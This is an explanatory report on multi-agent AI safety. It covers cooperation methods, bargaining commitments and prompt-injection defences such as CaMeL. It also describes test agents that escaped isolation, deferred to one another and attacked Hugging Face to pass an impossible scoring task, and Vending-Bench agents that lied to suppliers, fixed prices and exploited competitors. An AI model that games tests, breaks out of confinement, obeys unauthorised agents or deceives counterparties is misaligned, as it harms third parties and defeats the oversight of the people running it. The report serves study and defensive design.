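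An agent can learn a good strategy if its partner's behaviour settles within a fixed time, whatever happened before, because the agent can then test each strategy for that long and keep the best. A partner that remembers only the last few rounds meets this condition, but one that responds to the agent's whole history does not. Like the crate-lifting robot, it takes longer to notice a change the more rounds it has seen. An agent can also learn if it can narrow its partners down to a known set of types.

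Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only for good reason. For example, a partner might use the simplest strategy that is best given its beliefs, or reason only a few steps deep about what others think. Loftin and Oliehoek leave to future work whether such an assumption is enough for a guarantee. A developer can also make its own agent easier for partners to learn about by having it respond mainly to their recent conduct, so that they quickly find out that cooperating benefits them.

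### Training that takes others' learning into account

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that treat each other as part of a fixed environment during training usually end up defecting, because each adjusts to the other's current behaviour without accounting for its own effect on what the other learns.

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. Each time before changing its strategy, a LOLA agent calculates how the change would affect the co-player's next learning steps, and aims for a good payoff after those steps. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to cooperate. But the calculation requires access to the co-player's internal parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to provide.

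Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed this requirement with a method in which the learning-aware agent needs to see only the games. An ordinary learner plays a batch of games, updates its strategy and plays the next batch. The learning-aware agent remembers the whole sequence and updates only at the end, so its training rewards it for moves that change how the co-player behaves later.

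Meulemans and colleagues found that these agents came to cooperate through extortion rather than consideration. With ordinary learners, they learned to extort much as zero-determinant strategies do, rewarding the co-player just enough to make it cooperate more than they did. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

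The learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other in groups that also contained ordinary learners, but they defected in groups of learning-aware agents alone. This also explained why LOLA sometimes fails. When a LOLA agent looks many learning steps ahead, it imagines its co-player as an ordinary learner that it can extort, and two such agents both get low payoffs. When it looks only a few steps ahead, the co-player it imagines still resembles the real one.

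Learning-aware agents also did well in a game in which two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. When paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked less often than agents trained with earlier methods. Ordinary learners did most of the cleaning when paired with learning-aware agents, but still earned more than when paired with the agents trained with earlier methods.

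*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reached cooperation with a simpler design. Its agents used a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing its parameters. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

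The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms, in experiments repeated with ten random starts. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who they were facing. Because the agents had to work out who their partner was, they adapted during the game, which gave other learners a reason to influence them.

Adapting to a partner also makes an agent exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. A developer that releases an agent for anyone to study is in a similar position. The cooperation in these experiments arose between agents that kept training together, whereas finished agents from two companies usually first meet after deployment. Training with varied partners is still worthwhile, but a developer should also train an opponent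 against the finished agent to measure how much the opponent can extract.

### The Concordia contest

The experiments so far used small networks in games with a few possible moves. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 contest in which language-model agents met unfamiliar characters in text-based stories. The stories covered five kinds of situation: merchants haggling over prices, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating a defence alliance, and contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show.

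The 25 teams all had to use the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and could change only the software around it, such as its memory and the way it prepared each decision. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final scores came from 14 new ones. In some of these the agent was a *visitor*, alone among characters with a different strategy, and in others it was a *resident*, with copies of it forming the majority. Some of the other characters were stubborn, some were naively generous, and some cooperated only if others did.

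The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent that the organisers designed to act rationally. Scenarios that needed persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

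Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios. They may have tuned the agents to those scenarios, and a developer can also accidentally tune an agent to its own test partners.

The model was small even by 2024 standards, so its scores are little guide to what leading models can do now. But better reasoning may not make agents more cooperative. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in one-off games. Agents that see they would gain by defecting need a reason to expect consequences, and the benchmark also tested repetition, reputation, mediators and binding contracts as ways to sustain cooperation.

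### Programs that read each other

A developer can create consequences even in a single encounter if the other side can inspect its agent's strategy. In 2004, Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then moves. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium between such programs.

The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player that submits any other program makes CliqueBot defect and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. But CliqueBot defects if the other program's text has even one extra space, so strangers would have to agree on the exact code beforehand.

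*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more robust program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because it relies only on sound proofs, a program that will defect against it cannot trick it into cooperating.

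Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

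Reading real programs is harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing the opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have made this more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

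They also had Kimi K2 agents write programs and revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive tried feints and exploitation, but didn't score substantially more than their opponents. These models are now well behind the best, so reading short programs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

A bigger problem is that the other side must know the program it reads is the one that will act. Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave in every case by reading its parameters. A developer can instead put just the commitment into a small program. In the earlier file exchange, for example, a script could hold the agent's file and release it only when the other side's file has passed a check. The other side can read the script, but it still needs evidence that the model cannot bypass it.

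Partial information can also help. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about the other program, based for example on test questions or on knowing which company made it. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and when successful programs spread through a simulated population. They see this partly as a danger, because an agent may be colluding with another that is supposed to monitor it.

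### Bargaining without deciding who would win

Two sides that can verify each other's commitments still have to decide what to commit to. Suppose two companies' agents negotiate over a contract worth 10, and each can take a hard or a soft line. If both take a hard line, the companies end up in a lawsuit that leaves each 5 worse off than if they had never negotiated.

| | B is hard | B is soft |
|---|---|---|
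| **A is hard** | −5, −5 | 6, 4 |
| **A is soft** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

The companies could agree in advance to split the contract equally. But if each expects the other's agent to back down, each expects to get 6 and refuses an equal split of 5. A company may also pretend to expect this to get better terms. Sauerberg and Oesterheld see such disagreement about what would happen without an agreement as a general obstacle to reaching one.

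A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this question. It changes how the agents bargain so that every principal is at least as well off as in the original game, however the agents would have played it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) studied principals that jointly choose new instructions for their representatives. These instructions can restrict the available strategies and assign different values to the outcomes.

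In the contract game, the companies could agree that if both agents bargain hard, they will walk away with 0 each instead of going to court. They would also tell their agents to keep bargaining as if a clash still cost 5. If the agents play as before, the outcome changes only if they clash, in which case both companies are better off.

The second instruction is essential. Take the equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. When a clash costs 5, each is hard 10% of the time. If the agents know that a clash costs nothing, they take more risks:

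| | How often each agent is hard | Average payoff for each company |
|---|---|---|
| A clash leads to a lawsuit | 10% | 4.90 |
| No lawsuit, and the agents know it | 20% | 4.80 |
| No lawsuit, but the agents bargain as if there were one | 10% | 4.95 |

Making conflict cheaper without the instruction would thus leave both companies worse off on average, because it makes clashes four times as common.

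Each company must be able to check the other's instructions. If A's company secretly tells its agent that a clash is harmless, that agent can take a hard line every time and average 5.40, while B's company averages only 3.60. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study promises that the other side can check afterwards by observing the game. A single hard line doesn't prove that A's company cheated, because an honest agent also takes a hard line in one in ten negotiations.

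Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe an agreement that keeps the incentives real. In this game, the companies would promise that if both agents are hard, they will still share the contract equally but each pay an outsider 10. A clash then leaves each company with −5, so the agents have no reason to bargain differently. Before the negotiation, the companies sell the right to receive this total payment of 20. A buyer that expects a clash 1% of the time would pay up to 0.20. At that price, each company receives 0.10 whether or not the agents clash, and averages 5.00, the most each can get from an equal split.

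This requires enforceable contracts and a loss that money can reproduce. The buyer must also have no influence on the negotiation, and the agents must not learn the sale price until afterwards, since knowing it could change what they expect of each other.

### Surrogate goals

Both companies had to take part in those arrangements, but a developer can adopt a *surrogate goal* for its own agent alone, as long as the other side responds to it. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working there, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

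*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a local market. Bob can have his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses to withdraw and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

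Suppose Bob's withdrawal from the market is worth $80 to Alice, the advertisements would cost Bob $150, and his agent gives in to 60% of such threats. Alice expects to gain 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 = $8 from either threat. The advertisements cost Bob $60 on average (40% of $150). Burning the money instead removes that loss, but he still has to leave the market as often as before.

Alice must know about the surrogate goal and believe it affects the agent's decisions. If she thinks the agent would give in to a threat to burn money only half the time, that threat loses her $10 on average, so she will threaten advertisements instead. She must also be able to show that she would burn the money.

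Even if a threatener believes that the agent has a surrogate goal, she has no reason to target it if the agent responds the same way to ordinary threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate goal. But this may lead some people to make threats that weren't quite worthwhile before. Oesterheld and colleagues mention giving in less often to ordinary threats instead, which can harm the principal if the threatener hasn't noticed the surrogate goal.

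Researchers tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats, using 101 scenarios. Explaining the surrogate goal in the instructions worked poorly. A three-step procedure did much better: one call to the model checked for a threat to burn money, a second rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and a third answered the rewritten version without any mention of surrogate goals. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked slightly better than the three-step procedure but had more side effects. In unrelated situations where someone might burn money, training changed the probability of intervening by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step procedure.

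All of these models are old, and the agents could only give in or refuse. The experiment shows that a developer can build the required behaviour, but because no threatener took part, it doesn't show that anyone would redirect a threat in response. Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A developer should fix this before adding a surrogate goal.

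### When commitments collide

In the contract game, an agent that visibly commits to a hard line first leaves the other with a choice between payoffs of 4 and −5. Both developers therefore have a reason to commit early. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either finds out, and then neither can back down. Stronger commitments make this *commitment race* more dangerous.

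A developer can make its agent's hard line conditional, so that the agent gives way if the other side has already committed. This works only if the agent sees that commitment in time. It also rewards the other side for committing first.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes adding a renegotiation clause to programs that can read each other. Each program keeps its original strategy, but if both contain suitable clauses and their strategies would produce a wasteful outcome, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

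The two sides may still disagree about which better outcome to choose. In the contract game, payoffs of 6 and 4, 5 and 5, and 4 and 6 are all better for both companies than a lawsuit. If A's clause accepts only 6 and 4, and B's accepts only 4 and 6, the renegotiation fails and they go to court. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, safe improvements were much more common when payments were allowed, but players also tended to have more difficulty agreeing on one. A developer can reduce this risk by having its clause accept any outcome that is better than a clash, but a counterparty that reads the clause will then propose whichever of those outcomes is best for itself.

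## Deciding what to believe and obey when other agents send messages

An agent that deals with strangers gets much of its information from their messages. Suppose a purchasing agent asks for a quote on printer paper, and the supplier's agent replies that a box costs $18, stock will run out tonight, and the purchasing agent should pay a deposit at once. The developer has to treat the sender's authority to give instructions and the truth of its claims as separate questions. The supplier's agent may be right about the stock, but that gives it no authority to order a payment. The office manager who sent the purchasing agent can order it to buy paper, even if the manager is wrong about the price.

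### Who may give instructions

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the *operators* that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. When Claude negotiates with an agent that represents someone else, that agent is a *non-principal*, even if it is another copy of Claude.

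Claude doesn't have to follow a non-principal agent's instructions. If an email, a search result or a tool's output contains an instruction, Claude should treat it as information and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. The supplier's demand for a deposit is a fact about the supplier, which the agent can report to the office manager or treat as a reason to buy elsewhere. Anthropic still wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous to it, and may treat an agent with suspicion once it is clearly acting in bad faith.

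The same rules apply when Claude divides a task among subagents. Claude acts as their operator or user, so they follow its instructions, but whatever they send back is only information. If a subagent passes on an order from a malicious web page, Claude has no reason to obey it.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the chain of command: OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This chain does not include a counterparty's agent. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI stated that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default. Mowshowitz (2026),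 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

Both companies therefore want their models to ignore a counterparty's orders by default. Anthropic directly discusses agents that negotiate, and asks Claude to use judgement when roles are unclear. OpenAI's 2025 rule depends more on where text appears. If a developer's software puts a counterparty's message in the place reserved for the user, the model may mistake it for the user's request. With either company's model, the developer should deliver such messages as tool results and label each with its sender.

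A counterparty can also pretend to have authority, for example by writing that the office manager has already approved the deposit. Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Claude should be more careful with instructions that unlock new behaviour than with those that ask for more restraint. If a user's message includes text that supposedly comes from the operator and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would follow the same request from the user.

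That shortcut is riskier among competitors. A seller's agent could recommend "caution" about unfamiliar suppliers to stop a buyer's agent from comparing prices, and a rival could forge an order to pause an agent during an auction. Anthropic wants Claude to obey a request to pause if it genuinely comes from Anthropic. A developer that wants its agent to be easy to stop therefore needs a way to prove who is asking, such as a separate control channel that counterparties can't reach.

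### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

*Prompt injection* is text that someone places in an agent's input and that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the principal's request and the counterparty's message as one sequence of text. Labels show where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to respect them, so it may follow an instruction in the counterparty's message even when that breaks the developer's rules.

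Developers can train a model to ignore malicious instructions from other agents, but even a low failure rate is a problem when anyone can send messages. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Researchers have also adapted their attacks to specific defences and defeated many that rely on training or filtering.

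A developer can instead build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the office manager asks the agent to buy 100 boxes of paper from the cheapest approved supplier that can deliver by Friday, for at most $2,000. A system built like CaMeL could handle the request as follows:

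1. A planning model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program. The program asks each approved supplier for a quote, extracts a price and a delivery date from each reply, removes suppliers that can't deliver by Friday, and orders from the cheapest one left.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and collects the replies. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads each reply and fills in two fields, a number and a date. One reply also contains an order to pay a deposit into a new account. No field exists for this order, so it goes no further.
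4. The software keeps a record of where each value came from. Before paying, it checks rules that the developer wrote in advance. For example, the account number must come from the office's own list of suppliers, and the payment must not exceed $2,000.
5. If the order passes these checks, the software places it. Otherwise it stops or asks the manager.

Recording where values came from matters because an attacker may not need to change the program's steps to do harm. If the program took the account number from the supplier's reply, a false number would redirect the money even though every step ran as planned. The rule about account numbers prevents this.

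At worst, a supplier's message can make the second model return a false price or date. The agent might then choose the wrong supplier, but it would still choose an approved one and pay no more than $2,000. This protection holds even if neither model detects the attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, some with injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent completed. "Provable" means the guarantee follows from how the software works, but it covers only what the developer's rules cover.

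The drawbacks are likely to be greater for an agent that negotiates. If a supplier replies by asking which paper size the office needs, the program has no step for answering. The planner could include steps for common questions, but it can't anticipate every turn of a conversation. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the system asks the manager to confirm too many actions, the manager may start approving them without reading. The design therefore suits routine purchases better than open-ended bargaining.

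### Limiting risky combinations

A developer that can't rebuild its agent around such a design can follow a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an unsupervised agent to two of three risky abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

The purchasing agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' messages, knows the office's budget and can make payments. The developer could remove its ability to pay and have the manager approve each order. The developer could also split the work between two agents. The first would read messages without knowing the budget or payment details, and would pass only a price and a date to the second. If it passed on free text, an injected instruction could reach the second agent, and the split would offer little protection.

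The rule is easy to check but gives a weaker guarantee. An agent that reads untrusted messages and can place orders may still order the wrong goods, even if it has no private data to leak.

### One liar among four scouts

These defences restrict what a message can make an agent do, but they can't verify whether the message is true. A supplier that falsely promises delivery by Friday can win the order without giving the agent any instructions.

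Anthropic tested how well its models cope with false reports. In each trial, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts that each reported on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

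Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the northern road and 50 km/h on the southern one. Two honest scouts report 60 for the northern road, and a third scout lies and reports 20. An agent that averages the reports gets about 47 and wrongly takes the southern road. An agent that notices that two scouts contradict the third can ignore the liar from then on. If only one honest scout and the liar had reported, the agent would know that one of them was wrong but not which.

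As the dishonest scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while accuracy among the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal agent that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts contradicted it.

Real deception can be harder to detect. The dishonest scout lied at a constant rate, so its record revealed its dishonesty. A dishonest supplier could tell the truth about a hundred small orders and then lie about a large one. Comparing sources also works only while most of them are honest and independent. If three of the four scouts had agreed on the same lie, an agent that followed the majority would have ignored the honest one.

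### A fact that only one member knows

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents failed because they paid too little attention to a lone source. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one member knew favoured the right one. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. For example, all four might know that candidate A has more experience and better references than candidate B, while only one knows that A has lost the licence the job requires.

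The agents discussed the choice and then voted. The better option won a majority in about 85% of trials with groups of Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17% to 36% with groups running on the other models. A single coin toss would have been right half the time. One agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every trial, so the task wasn't too hard for the models.

A group can fail if the agent with the decisive fact doesn't mention it or stops arguing for it too soon. It can also fail if the other agents dismiss that fact because everything they know supports a different conclusion. Anthropic notes that groups of people make the same mistakes.

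A developer controls only one member of such a group, but that member can help with both problems. It can state what it knows before anyone votes, explain why the fact should settle the matter, and ask each of the other agents for facts nobody has mentioned. If another agent knows the decisive fact and stays silent even when asked, the developer's agent can do no more.

### Why one level of scepticism fails

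The two experiments reward opposite responses to a report that nobody else supports. Suppose an agent has a single setting, *w*, which is the probability that it believes such a report. When the report is a lie, the agent is right with probability 1 − *w*. When the report contains the decisive fact, it is right with probability *w*. If the two situations are equally common, its average accuracy is

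½(1 − *w*) + ½*w* = ½,

whatever the value of *w*. Making the agent more suspicious helps in one situation and hurts equally in the other. The balance changes if lies are more common than neglected facts, but no single setting does well in both cases.

The agent can do better by checking whether the other sources were in a position to know if the report is true. The lying scout contradicted scouts that had observed the same road. The other agents had no information about the lost licence, so none of them contradicted the agent that knew about it. The agent should distrust a report that conflicts with other agents' observations, and investigate one that conflicts only with their conclusions.

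An agent can also ask whether the sender would gain from being believed. A supplier gains from convincing a buyer that stock will run out tonight but not from admitting that a rival delivers faster, so the admission deserves more trust. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness.

*Reputation* gives senders a reason to be honest. Suppose a supplier's agent earns 1 from each honest deal, and each deal leads to another with a probability of 95%. Its future deals are then worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19. If buyers always detect lies and abandon any supplier that tells one, lying is worthwhile only when it gains the supplier more than 19. A buyer's agent should therefore rely on reputation only when the sender would lose more by lying than it could gain. Otherwise, it needs other evidence or a deposit. Anthropic points out that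 agents currently tend to enter a market with no reputation to lose.

*Cross-checking* means getting the same information from another source, and it helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If three independent sources agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%.

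If two of them merely copied the third, the figure is still 80%. For three agents that run on the same model, the figure may fall somewhere in between, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Provenance*, a record of where a claim came from, lets an agent detect such copying. The purchasing agent could ask for the original stock record and the time of the last count instead of relying on what three resellers say. A digital signature can show who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. But the issuer may have signed a false record, so the agent still relies on the issuer's honesty and competence.

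### When other agents are already doing it

Agents can also influence each other by example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Cotra and Wijk work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

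OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they were looking for another way to pass.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

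Wijk and colleagues had an AI system identify the reason or reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the program that would score them or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. The investigators didn't check these labels closely. The labels suggest that most agents expected the attack to help with their own task, and that a sizeable minority also acted for other agents or at their direction.

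It is hard to tell how much the group changed its members' behaviour. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. But Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually receptive. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

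Other research is mixed. Anderson cites one study in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone, and another in which it was easy to prevent bad behaviour from spreading between agents. He suspects the second result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group.

### Orders from agents without authority

No agent in the group had authority over the others, but many took orders anyway. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed tasks on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task so the group could learn from the result, and one of these agents reasoned that it should "obey collective".

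According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents played an important part in this deference. A subagent has to follow the agent in charge of it, and training may have taught the model to follow any agent that assigns work. A developer could reduce this risk by also training on cases where an agent without authority gives plausible orders and the right response is to continue the original task. In some of these cases, the other agent should offer useful facts along with its orders, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore all messages from other agents.

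The agents sometimes treated silence as permission too. One proposed a high-stakes step and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected. It waited about 40 seconds, received no reply and proceeded. An objection from another agent is worth considering, but the lack of one doesn't show that a principal would approve.

Influence from other agents occasionally prevented harm. One agent considered emailing a real person to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the group for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. In another case, an agent judged the activity on the board malicious and decided not to take part.

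But the investigators found no agent that alerted a human. Between three and six agents considered doing so in their reasoning. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to reach anyone, and some reported to the message board instead. A developer can remove the first two obstacles by giving its agent a reporting tool and stating in its instructions that reporting serious problems is part of the job. Nobody has shown that this would have stopped the attack, but it would have taken little effort.

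### A shared belief that was false

The agents put much of their effort into making their results look legitimate because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. They had inferred this from a research paper about the test, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Hundreds of agents acted on the belief, but their agreement added almost no evidence for it, since they relied on the same paper and ran on nearly identical models.

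In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the incident with research on how people communicate in disasters. He argues that a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs or exceeding its authority, so good coordination is not evidence that the group's beliefs are accurate or its actions are permitted. The agents built shared tools, divided up their work and set up mailboxes for each other while they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and attacked a company unrelated to their tasks.

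Better proof of identity wouldn't have corrected the belief. At first, any agent could post under any name, and one triggered an unintended response by accidentally posting as another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but nobody had verified that claim. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

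### One developer's agents

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, so the incident is limited evidence about how agents from different companies would influence one another. Similar training may explain why the agents understood each other's terse messages so quickly and why so many made the same choice. Agents from several developers might have disagreed more, or they might have deferred to each other just as readily if their developers had all trained them to work as subagents.

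The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, because there were too many to read. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Because the agents had a common origin, OpenAI could also have tried to prevent the attack by changing the training of every agent involved. In a mixed group, a developer could only make its own agent less likely to follow the others. That would keep the agent from adding to the harm, and its objection might persuade some of the rest, as the objection to the email did. A developer can at least make sure that its agent never treats the number of other agents taking a step as permission to take it, particularly when they all run on the same model.

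## Keeping a hardened agent from cheating, colluding or escalating

A *hardened agent* is one that its developer has trained or configured to resist exploitation by other agents. It should recognise scams, bargain firmly and protect its work from interference. But such training can teach an agent bad habits. If it learns to bargain by trial and error, it may start inventing rival offers because they work as well as real ones. It may also learn to expect attacks and retaliate against an agent that meant no harm. The best-documented example comes from tests in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a series of Anthropic's Claude models in charge of a simulated vending machine.

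### A year in charge of a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent owes $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

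Some of the simulated suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices, or by offering a good deal and then switching to a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told that its primary goal is profit and that it will be evaluated only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

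In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. Futurism describes an early case in which a Claude model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, and it sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

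### Taking the hardening out

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so the company dropped that training for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved clearly better than earlier models, which had lied about paying refunds and used their control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. Andon Labs found no such deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8. The model still took part in price-fixing, but less often than its predecessors.

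Opus 4.8 was also much easier to defraud. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

The missing training may not explain all of these losses. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often to stay within its memory limit. If an agent loses track of which supplier cheated it when it condenses its record, it may well pay that supplier again. Opus 4.8 also often left the machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At a lower reasoning setting, it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

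Resisting scams is also a different skill from exploiting others, since an agent can turn down a $9,000 membership without lying to anyone. Opus 4.7's training seems to have taught both skills, and removing that training weakened them. Anthropic was then working on training that would restore the business skills while keeping the agent honest.

### Cartels and broken truces

The next model, Fable 5, returned to some of the earlier conduct. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena games with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

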